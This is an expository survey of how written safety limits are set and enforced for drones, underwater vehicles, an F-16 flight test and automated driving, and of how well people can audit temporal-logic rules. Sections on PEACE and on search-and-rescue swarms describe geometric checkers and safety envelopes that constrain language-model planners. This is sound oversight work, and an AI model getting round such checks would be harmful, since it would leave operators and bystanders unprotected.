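The minimum height a vehicle should keep above the seabed depends on its sensors. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) reports simulated missions over a flat bottom and over terrain with bumps more than 4 metres tall. The vehicle could measure its height but had no forward-facing sensor, so it had to stay higher to avoid hitting the bottom. A 3-metre minimum wouldn't protect such a vehicle from a steep 4-metre bump, because the vehicle can't measure the bump before reaching it.

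A minimum altitude meant to protect an underwater vehicle can make its mission impossible if it is set too high. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) models a vehicle searching for a pipeline. From higher up, the vehicle sees more of the seabed and seaweed is less likely to wrap around its thrusters, but in murky water it must descend to see the seabed at all. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) describes software that moves a similar simulated vehicle closer to the pipeline when visibility drops below a threshold. A fixed minimum altitude therefore determines how clear the water must be for the vehicle to do its job.

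### Uncertain position and lost contact

An underwater vehicle can measure its depth from water pressure, but GPS doesn't reach it, so it has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. An unmeasured current of 0.2 metres per second would carry it 720 metres off in an hour and 4.3 kilometres in six. A rule that keeps it inside a permitted area needs a margin that grows with the time since its last position fix. If the boundary is 1 kilometre away and the current could be this strong, the vehicle has to surface for a new fix within 83 minutes, even if its estimated position hasn't changed.

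Drones can lose track of their position too. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that checks each operator command against limits on altitude, terrain clearance and area, and shortens or rejects any manoeuvre that would break them. It also blocks the manoeuvre if its confidence in its position is below a set minimum. They tested a lab prototype with a simple simulated drone, and the model doesn't yet account for wind or GPS drift. In *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) track other people's drones from the ground and calculate where each is likely to go next, to warn of a breach before it happens.

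An underwater glider is out of contact whenever it is submerged, so its rule for lost contact has to depend on how long contact has been lost. A field log from Rutgers University (2022) lists "no comms for a while" as the reason a glider was at the surface. Operators can also set a glider to abort after a longer silence. *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010) advises making that time long enough for the mission's other rules to act first, so that the abort is a last resort.

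These rules trigger in real operations. On 10 March 2026, a glider aborted its mission for running over time, and two hours later it was at the surface running a mission called "lastgasp" (Rutgers University, 2026). The log gives the cause of the abort, but its details field is blank, so it is unclear whether the rule saved the glider or only interrupted it. The 2022 log also lists an abort for excessive depth during a mission called "od.mi", which may have been a test of the depth rule.

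Published field tests of newer safety software are limited. In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), researchers removed a vehicle's lower rudder, and the software replanned with a turning radius of 12 metres instead of 4, at half the speed. The test is useful because a vehicle that turns more widely needs more room at a boundary. But it took place in a calm lake with wireless coverage everywhere, at depths of no more than 0.3 metres, where the vehicle could neither hit the bottom nor lose contact.

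### The energy needed to get back

A common energy rule is to turn back when the battery reaches a fixed percentage. For a drone, the energy it needs depends on its distance from home and on the wind. Let D be the distance, v the drone's speed through the air, w the headwind on the way back and P the power it uses. The energy left, E, must satisfy

E ≥ P · D/(v − w) + R

where R is a reserve for landing and for errors. If w is as large as v, the drone can't get home at all.

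Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second, can stay in the air for 30 minutes on a full battery, and is 3 kilometres from home. Not counting the reserve, it needs the following:

| Headwind on the way back | Time to return | Battery needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 s | 11% |
| 5 m/s | 300 s | 17% |
| 10 m/s | 600 s | 33% |
| 13 m/s | 1,500 s | 83% |

A rule to turn back at 25% battery would be needlessly cautious in still air, but against a 10 m/s headwind the drone would run out of power 750 metres from home. The problem is hard to notice on the outward flight, because the same wind is then a tailwind and the drone covers the 3 kilometres in two minutes.

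For an underwater vehicle, depth and currents play the same role. A fixed voltage probably works better for a glider than for a drone, since a glider only has to reach the surface, where it can float until someone collects it.

### Repairing a shield in the game Seaquest

Even a rule that includes distance fails if the vehicle uses energy faster than its designers expected. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with oxygen instead of energy. They used the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots sharks. It is a simple video game, so the results are not evidence about currents, sensors or real submarines.

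The submarine holds up to 64 units of oxygen and is meant to lose one per step underwater. The greatest depth is 92, and the submarine rises 4 per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the bottom. The researchers computed a shield from this model. The specification required that oxygen never reach zero and that the submarine eventually reach divers at each depth.

After training, they changed the game so that once oxygen had fallen to 48 units, it dropped by two per step. A submarine at the bottom with 24 units is safe under the original model, but at the new rate it runs out of oxygen after 12 steps, about halfway up. The repair works as follows:

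1. A checker notices that oxygen is falling faster than the specification assumes.
2. The software weakens the assumption, so that the submarine may lose either one or two units per step.
3. It tests whether the submarine can still meet every guarantee. It can't, because a trip to the bottom and back takes 46 steps, which now use about 75 units.
4. It drops the goals of rescuing divers at two of the depth levels and keeps the rule that oxygen never reaches zero.
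5. It computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

The table shows averages over five training runs per method. "Safe" is the share of games in which the submarine never ran out of oxygen. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are forms of constrained reinforcement learning and use no shield.

| Method | Reward, normal oxygen | Safe | Reward, faster loss | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 19% | 0 | 0% |
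| Shield that ignores depth | 377 | 100% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Shield from the original model | 224 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 262 | 100% | 76 | 100% |
| Shield that repairs itself | 225 | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| CPO | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 100% | 22 | 100% |

Once the oxygen model was wrong, the unrepaired shields were almost useless. The shield that ignores depth, which resembles a fixed battery threshold, earned the highest reward while the model was right. A fixed threshold can therefore work well if it covers the worst case, but here the worst case changed. The constrained methods stayed safe without a model, but they played so cautiously that they earned little reward.

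The self-repairing shield also benefited from the timing of the change. At the faster rate, surfacing from the bottom uses 46 units of oxygen, and the submarine had 48 when the rate changed, so it could still surface from any depth. If the rate had changed at 40 units, the shield could not have saved a submarine at the bottom. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repair always finds a specification the system can meet, but in that case it could have done so only by weakening the oxygen rule.

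Someone also has to decide which rule to relax when two conflict. The researchers' other test was a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. When both happened at once, relaxing either rule would have resolved the conflict, and the researchers assumed that the methane rule mattered more.

The software removed an assumption that a variable called "faster_rate" would stay false, so the specification apparently already had a name for faster oxygen loss. This suggests another limitation, because real faults may involve something that nobody thought to name. The method's advantage is that the repair record lists exactly which assumption failed and which goals the software gave up, so an engineer can review the decision afterwards.

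### How early a drone must turn

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a vehicle must not cross, either outwards from a permitted area or inwards to a prohibited one. The software has to act before the drone reaches it. A quadcopter can stop in the air, so at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking rate b, it needs the same stopping distance as a car:

vt + v²/2b

A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so it must turn to avoid crossing a fence. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the radius of a level turn, R = v²/(g tan φ), where v is the drone's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. A drone heading straight at the fence gets closer by R before it is flying parallel to it, so in still air it needs a distance of vt + R, where t is the time before the turn begins.

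In the table, the quadcopter is assumed to react in half a second and brake at 5 m/s², and the fixed-wing drone is assumed to take one second to react and roll into a 45-degree bank.

| Vehicle | Reacting | Stopping or turning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter at 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| Quadcopter at 28 m/s (100 km/h) | 14 m | 78 m | 92 m |
| Fixed-wing drone at 20 m/s | 20 m | 41 m | 61 m |
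| The same drone with a 10 m/s tailwind | 30 m | 78 m | 108 m |

Wind makes a large difference because it still pushes a drone towards the fence when the drone is pointing along it. With this tailwind, the drone has to turn 120 degrees instead of 90 before it stops getting closer. Any error in the measured position adds to the total. Singletary and colleagues report an outdoor test in which a quadcopter flying at more than 100 km/h stopped without crossing a vertical geofence.

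### Limits around a language model

Written limits are especially useful when a language model plans the flight, since its plans can be wrong in ways nobody foresaw. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), the model turns an instruction into a list of commands, such as "take off to 5 metres" and "move forward 3 metres". A separate program checks each movement before it reaches the autopilot. If the target altitude is outside the permitted band, the program changes it to the nearest permitted value. If a command would breach the geofence, the program cancels it and the model gets a limited chance to replan.

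The check uses only geometry, so engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the language model. But it enforces only the limits it contains. Suppose the language model sets a target altitude of 150 metres to clear a 130-metre mast, and the maximum allowed altitude is 120 metres. Lowering the target to 120 metres would satisfy the altitude rule but send the drone towards the mast. Cancelling the command, as PEACE does for geofence breaches, would be safer.

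Uysal and colleagues wrote 108 instructions for a simulated drone, eight of which tested safety violations. They call the results preliminary and don't report success rates. They found that movements with explicit distances worked most reliably, and that an undetected failure in one step of a longer mission could disrupt the rest of the mission.

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) applies the same idea to drones searching for missing people. Language models interpret clues, such as a red hat floating in a lake, and suggest where to search next. Every flight must stay above a minimum altitude, within a maximum distance from home and inside permitted areas, avoid prohibited areas, and keep a battery reserve. No plan may override this safety envelope, however strong the model's justification.

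Other parts of the system can request human approval for a flight into prohibited airspace, for example to reach a capsized boat. If the envelope is non-negotiable, someone has to redraw the prohibited area before the drone can fly there. This is probably good, because it makes the exception a recorded human decision. The published tests provide little evidence about the envelope, because the simulation mainly tested whether the system interpreted clues sensibly, and it left out take-off and collision avoidance to run faster.

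### Flight tests on an F-16

The strongest evidence from a real aircraft comes from a September 2024 test of Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary and colleagues ran the test with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Guardrails is based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin may shrink. A human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to break the limits.

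Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to any limit if it started the turn now. This gives a margin h. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Engineers choose the positive number β. Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises to 1 at the edge. Suppose the pilot rolls towards the fence at 40 degrees per second while the backup manoeuvre calls for a roll away from it at 10 degrees per second. At λ = 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the fence at 15 degrees per second, but at λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

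The team completed all 14 planned tests:

- **Altitude:** With a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,919 metres), the jet stayed between them. It bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit.
- **Geofence:** The pilot flew straight at the fence. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards it.
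- **Load:** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.
- **All three together:** In one ten-minute test, the pilot attacked the limits several times. The fence and the floor held, and the load again went slightly over.

The load limit affects how early the jet must turn to stay inside the geofence. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load is 1/cos φ, so a 4 g limit allows a bank of at most about 75 degrees. At 200 metres per second, that gives a turn radius of about 1,050 metres. A 2 g limit would allow a bank of only 60 degrees and would more than double the radius, so the jet would have to start turning over a kilometre earlier.

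The load exceeded the limit because the software capped only the commanded load, which the aircraft briefly overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or a better model of the controls. Their model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, so they propose further limits. The safety floor was high above the ground, so crossing it would have been harmless. The lead author runs a company that is commercialising this kind of technology. The tests are nevertheless good evidence that software can enforce several written limits at once on a fast aircraft, even against a hostile pilot. They didn't include a learned controller, although the method treats its commands the same way as a pilot's.

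### What aviation standards require

In these systems, a simple checked program supervises a complicated one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls this arrangement run-time assurance. It lets developers use software, such as a neural network autopilot, that they can't certify by traditional methods, provided other components keep it within bounds. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor watches the aircraft or the autopilot, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. These supervising components must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment.

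The standard distinguishes the bound from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the fixed-wing drone in still air, the fence is the bound and the threshold is at least 61 metres before it. Designers set both values, which may change during flight, for example with the wind. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. By that definition, the F-16's load protection failed if its bound was exactly 4 g, but not if the designers set the bound slightly higher and used 4 g as the threshold.

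The system works only where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can still escape it, so designers must also establish where both conditions hold. A drone with too little battery to get home does not meet them, even if its monitor works perfectly.

ASTM lists the standard as active, but it is an industry practice, not a law. When the committee wrote it, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones that contain such software. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the reasoning behind the revision. One of them is an employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which suggests official interest but doesn't amount to approval. The FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones restrict altitude, flights beyond the operator's sight, night flights and flights over people, as Cleland-Huang and colleagues note. A developer can take an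 altitude limit from such rules, but still has to work out how far below that limit the drone must stop climbing.

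## The work of writing a specification

Unlike a drone regulation that sets an altitude limit, most traffic rules don't give developers a number. Even a one-sentence rule needs several additions before a program can apply it. German law, for example, lets drivers overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the other vehicle. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* includes a formula for this rule. To make a car obey the rule, people have to supply everything in the table.

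| What people supply | In the overtaking rule |
|---|---|
| The rule itself | A car that passes another on the left must stay substantially faster until it is in front |
| Predicates | Definitions of "behind", "left of", "in front of" and "substantially faster" |
| Thresholds | A speed advantage of at least 10 km/h |
| A model of motion | How quickly the car can reach the speed it needs |
| Assumptions about others | The slower vehicle doesn't speed up while the car passes |
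| Priorities and exceptions | What to do if the speed limit leaves no room for a 10 km/h advantage |

The 10 km/h figure comes from a court decision about lorries, and the researchers used it for cars because they had no other. The assumption about the slower vehicle also matters, because if a car passes a lorry at 90 km/h and the lorry speeds up from 80 to 85, the car breaks the rule without changing its own speed.

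### What projects have counted

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company to turn the German rules for motorway driving into formulas. Their account appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2023). The team identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalized 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms.

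The formulas needed more than 600 terms. The team assumed that a car could observe half of these directly, and used those to define the other half. Fewer than 60 terms lacked a complete definition, but they left 38% of the formulas incomplete. That is about what one would expect, since if one term in ten is incomplete, a rule that uses five terms has a 41% chance of containing at least one incomplete term.

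Writing rules for even a single road sign can take a lot of legal work. German regulations set two rules for the solid white line: drivers must not cross or straddle it, and they must keep to its right if it separates opposing traffic. In another paper from the workshop, Borges, Wüst and colleagues collected 173 court decisions about this sign, 35 of which contained a legal norm. Three to five legal experts examined each relevant passage and then agreed on a wording. They ended up with 21 rules, though the paper gives 16 in one place. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 20 rules of this kind and gave it 60 predicates from earlier manual work.

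| Project | Rules | Predicates or terms | Numerical parameters | Expert effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westhofen and colleagues, motorway driving | 111 | more than 600 | not reported | hours not reported |
| *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, dual carriageways | 6 | 19 | 7, plus braking limits | hours not reported |
| Borges and colleagues, solid white line | 21 | not yet in logic | not yet in logic | 3–5 experts per passage, hours not reported |
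| Zin and colleagues, solid white line | 20 | 60 supplied | not reported | hours not reported |

These projects don't report the hours spent, so they can't be used to estimate how much work it would take to encode a complete traffic code. The number of rules is a poor substitute because it depends on how people write them. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), an expert system for Danish traffic law, encodes one paragraph about instructions from signs, road markings and traffic lights as a single rule, which software then expands into six. Maierhofer and colleagues instead combined several legal sources into each of their motorway formulas.

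### Why legal text resists translation

Some legal terms are deliberately open-ended so that courts can apply them to unforeseen situations. For example, German drivers may only travel at a speed that keeps them in constant control of the vehicle. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* treats this as a limit on the forces between tyres and road. In *TR2MTL*, a test of translation by language models, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) replaced such wording with a requirement to stay below the maximum speed limit. A car driving just below that limit on ice could meet the requirement and still slide off the road.

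Putting a number on an undefined term can also narrow it more than the law does. German drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but the law doesn't define "dense". The dual-carriageway formulas require at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. On two lanes, each vehicle then has about 9 metres of lane, including its own length, so the exception would apply only in a jam.

Westhofen and colleagues deal with open terms by writing two versions of a rule. For example, drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, with exceptions such as driving in a convoy and moving off after waiting in traffic. One version confirms compliance if every vehicle outside a convoy keeps the distance. The other reports a violation only if a vehicle outside a convoy is too close while moving faster than 10 metres per second. If a car outside a convoy follows too closely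 at 5 metres per second, the result is inconclusive. The two versions are useful for judging recorded drives, but a car on the road still has to choose a distance at that speed.

Legal texts also leave out what every driver knows. A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, so the formula needs "or" where the text has "and". Engineers and lawyers may also define a word as ordinary as "vehicle" differently. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, an engineer trains a detector only on vehicles with wheels, but the lawyer's definition doesn't require wheels. The car might then behave illegally near vehicles without them.

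Courts fill some of these gaps. The German regulations don't define overtaking, and Rizaldi and colleagues' definition requires the car to return to its lane. Under a 1968 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, however, passing another vehicle is enough to count as overtaking.

Court decisions can also add exceptions to traffic regulations. The regulations forbid crossing a solid line, but German courts let drivers cross it to pass a parked vehicle if this endangers nobody. Drivers may not cross it to pass a vehicle that has stopped only briefly or is waiting to turn left. A program written from the regulations alone would wait behind a parked van until the van left.

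Some contradictions remain. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn. The regulations don't make merging an exception to right of way, and courts often divide the blame after a collision. An engineer who gives one rule priority is making a legal decision that lawmakers have left open. Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules by hand in a logic that lets an exception override a general rule, but somebody still has to establish which rule is the exception.

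A specification for one country may not suit another. The United States, China and Japan have yet to sign or ratify the Vienna Convention, on which the German rules are based. The dual-carriageway researchers applied their formulas to recordings from Germany and China, and drivers in the Chinese recording broke the 10 km/h rule much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was different regulations, a different local idea of "substantially higher", or different traffic.

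### Machine-readable traffic codes

Governments have mostly started with the easier task of publishing which limits apply where. In the UK, digital traffic regulation orders are meant to make local rules such as speed limits and parking restrictions readable by vehicles. TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* reports an industry complaint that their expected date had slipped from July 2025 to October and then towards 2026. The signatories argue that automated vehicles can't comply with the rules of the road without this data. Drive Sweden's *Municipalities data deliveries in traffic regulations of the future* describes a project on similar data from Swedish municipalities. A car can use such data to look up a street's 30 km/h limit, but the data doesn't define "substantially higher" or "in constant control".

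Other official projects cover the rules of driving themselves. *Prestudy of the digitalisation of traffic regulations and restrictions* (Kilpiö, Sirkiä and colleagues, 2022) recommended a machine-readable version of Finland's road traffic act. CEDR, an organisation of European road authorities, has studied how to represent traffic rules digitally. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of regulations in 2021, according to the survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll. It has since sponsored a model plan, set out in *Automated Driving Systems Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (Garrett, Ma and colleagues, 2024), and a guide to writing voluntary specifications, *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024). Because the specifications are voluntary, two manufacturers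 could still interpret the same law differently.

Researchers have proposed formats for a complete code. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022) suggests turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. Software could then run several automata together to find rules that conflict, such as the two German rules about merging. McLachlan and colleagues translated UK rules into structured English and then into logic, with diagrams called "Lawmaps" that both lawyers and engineers can follow. They tested the method on 23 rules. Bhuiyan and colleagues consider it suitable only for simple rules, such as those on traffic lights and seat belts.

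### When the law changes

A change in the law may alter a single number or the meaning of several rules. If a court raised the minimum speed advantage to 20 km/h, an engineer would edit one threshold. Changing the definition of overtaking has wider effects. To follow the 1968 decision, the dual-carriageway researchers redefined "behind", "left" and "in front" so that they overlap, which changed the meaning of two of their six rules. Engineers may also have to retrain a controller that was trained under the old rules, as Krasowski and Althoff's ship controllers were.

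To make such changes safely, engineers need a record of which legal text and which interpretation each formula depends on. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) demonstrates such a record for part of the German traffic code. It cites the 2013 version of the regulations and the 2021 version of the administrative guidance. It documents the reasoning in the form of a German legal opinion: posing the question, defining the terms, applying them to the case and stating the result. If the guidance changes, an engineer can look up which definitions relied on it.

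Court decisions are harder to keep up with than legislation. Borges and colleagues searched a collection that goes back to 1949, and judges at Germany's lower courts choose whether to publish their decisions. A specification could therefore lack an exception that a court has already recognised.

### Translation by language models

In the 2024 test, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke wrote 50 pairs of traffic rules and temporal logic formulas. They showed each model two examples and asked it to translate other rules into formulas. GPT-4 translated 72.9% correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8% when they didn't. The method translated three of six marine rules correctly. The most common errors were wrong logical connectives, such as "and" for "or", followed by wrong predicates. The researchers intended the system to produce drafts for people to correct.

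In September 2026, Zin and colleagues tried to remove the human editor. Their prompt takes OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through four stages, which they illustrate with the rule that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not overtake by using the oncoming lane:

1. The model identifies who acts, what they do and how, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it. It also lists unstated facts, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
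2. It describes the scene in ordinary language, with a slower vehicle ahead of the driver.
3. It translates the result into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and adds a short explanation.
4. It puts everything into a standard format.

A Prolog rule has a conclusion that follows when all its conditions are true. Here the conclusion is `prohibited(overtake(Driver, Vehicle))`, and there are seven conditions.

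| Condition in Prolog | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `driving_on(Driver, Lane1)` | The driver is in lane 1 |
| `driving_on(Vehicle, Lane1)` | The other vehicle is in lane 1 too |
| `adjacent(Lane1, Lane2)` | Lane 2 is next to lane 1 |
| `oncoming_lane(Lane2, Lane1)` | Lane 2 is for oncoming traffic |
| `separated_by_line(Lane1, Line, Lane2)` | A line separates the lanes |
| `solid_white(Line)` | The line is solid and white |
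| `do_by(overtake(Driver, Vehicle), use_lane(Driver, Lane2))` | The driver would overtake by using lane 2 |

Suppose a car is behind a tractor and its planner proposes to overtake in the oncoming lane. All seven conditions are true, so the program prohibits the manoeuvre. If the car could pass a cyclist without leaving its lane, the last condition would be false and the rule would not apply. For a parked van, the answer depends on whether `driving_on` is true of a vehicle that isn't moving. The Prolog rule doesn't define this, and a definition that includes parked vehicles could remove the courts' exception for them.

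The four-stage prompt translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly (75%). Two baselines were each given 19 translated examples. The one that started from the same ordinary wording as the four-stage prompt got 12 right (60%), and the one that started from rules in a controlled form of English got 11 right (55%). All three methods had the same 60 predicates. The four-stage prompt succeeded on four rules where the ordinary-wording baseline failed, and failed on one where that baseline succeeded. With so few rules, chance could easily explain this difference.

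All three methods failed on the same three rules. The first forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. The translations left out the link between the narrow lane and the prohibition. The second rule lets a pedestrian trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The third states that crossing the line doesn't in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking.

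Zin and colleagues describe the translation as free of human intervention, which is true only of the step they tested. Legal experts had extracted the rules from court decisions, the predicates came from earlier manual translations, and people judged the output. The model did not give a number for "safe distance" and tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into prohibitions with no reference to time.

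GPT-4.1 was well over a year old by then, and OpenAI had released much stronger models, so the 75% is a poor guide to what current models can do. A newer model would probably confuse "and" with "or" less often. But no model can find a threshold in the law if neither lawmakers nor courts have set one.

Instructions for a single flight are easier to translate than traffic law. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, trained a small model on 20,000 pairs of instructions and STL formulas. On 4,000 other pairs from the same dataset, 98.0% of its formulas exactly matched the reference, compared with 45.2% before this training. The model has half a billion parameters and outperformed one with 13 billion, which scored 94.8%, so suitable training data mattered more than size for this task.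 The test doesn't show how the model would handle a traffic code, where people may disagree about what the reference formula should be.

Ping and colleagues also repair instructions that the drone can't carry out. In one simulation, an operator tells it to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 20 seconds. The planner finds no possible route and identifies the smallest set of conflicting requirements. A language model then selects whether to relax the deadline or the definition of the goal, and an optimiser calculates by how much, in this case extending the deadline to 30 seconds. With a top speed of 5 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s², a drone starting from rest can fly about 87 metres in 20 seconds and 137 metres in 30, which leaves room for the detour.

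The language model can't change the rules on obstacles and no-fly zones, so it can't make a flight possible by removing a safety rule. It could still relax the wrong part of the task. For example, it might relax the deadline for a drone carrying a defibrillator, when arriving on time may matter more than landing exactly at the goal.

### Writing, proving and getting the rule right

Language models can already draft formulas, which makes writing a rule less work. Proving that software meets the rule is a separate task, and it is getting easier too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A proof about a car is harder because it also needs a model of how the car moves and assumptions about other drivers, and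 people have to judge whether the model and assumptions are realistic.

The remaining work is to check whether the rule is correct. Westhofen and colleagues define success as software that judges a situation legal exactly when a legal expert would, and they don't expect anyone to achieve this fully for traffic rules. They had created simulations for only 26 of their 111 formulas. The dual-carriageway researchers had not yet asked legal experts to check their interpretation of the law.

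This kind of mistake can be easy to miss even in a short formula. In a real flight, Ping and colleagues told a drone to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all no-fly zones. The model's formula requires the drone to visit each area within 60 seconds and to stay out of five no-fly zones during those 60 seconds. The drone did both, but the formula places no restriction on the flight home, and a proof that the software satisfies the formula would not reveal the omission.

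## Whether people can read and check the rules

Anyone who read the drone's formula closely could have noticed that its no-fly zones stopped applying after 60 seconds. The case for auditing written rules is that people will find mistakes like this before a machine acts on them. Some systems depend on such audits. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, software that translates instructions into temporal logic and builds a robot's plan from the formula. The plan is correct only relative to that formula, so someone has to check that the translation expresses what the user wanted, and in experiments people have done this kind of checking badly.

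### Judging rules for a game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. Blue agents on a grid must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Each question showed a starting position and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, with three possible answers:

- The rules are valid, because every plan that satisfies them wins.
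- The rules are invalid, because no plan can satisfy them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan can satisfy them and still lose.

Suppose the rules require a blue agent to bring the flag home within 30 steps and to keep away from red agents for the first 20. Many plans that satisfy these rules win, but an agent could also run into a red agent at step 22 while following them, so the rules are invalid. The drone's formula had the same kind of flaw.

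After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. They got 45% right on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing would have scored 33%. Half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants accepted rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety audit, wrongly accepting a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the accepted rule permits an accident.

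Participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident in both their correct and incorrect answers. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores.

The researchers also tried presenting the rules as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although all the rules were short (17 to 49 symbols).

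Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 they found, three cited social science research to support the claim, and none tested it on people other than the authors.

### Asking people to show their work

Siu's group then tested whether people judge rules better if they have to produce examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, recruited 55 people for a simpler game with only two answers, valid or invalid. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged ten sets of rules each, and the researchers divided most of them into three groups:

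- The control group only gave answers.
- The second group had to draw routes first. To call the rules valid, they had to draw three routes that satisfied the rules and won. To call them invalid, they had to draw one that satisfied the rules and lost.
- The third group did the same, but a monitor rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
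| Routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes took much longer but had no clear benefit, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider these rates unacceptable for most real uses. Adding reviewers would help only a little. If three people were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 72% of the time.

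In the group without a monitor, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to satisfy. When the rules were invalid, participants who wrongly accepted them were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied the rules than those who correctly rejected them. Three routes that really do win can make a bad rule look good. Some participants who rejected a bad rule apparently did so for the wrong reason, because of a losing route that the rule already forbade.

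This time, participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid rules than valid ones, so the affirmation bias may depend on how the question is asked. One participant described a good way to avoid it: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Auditors of a driving rule could likewise imagine a car programmed to crash and check whether the rule would stop it.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

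To judge a rule, people must understand what it says and then work out what it allows. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the first step for formulas in linear temporal logic. They started the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They tested students who had taken several lectures on the logic and researchers who had used it or at least encountered it.

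| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

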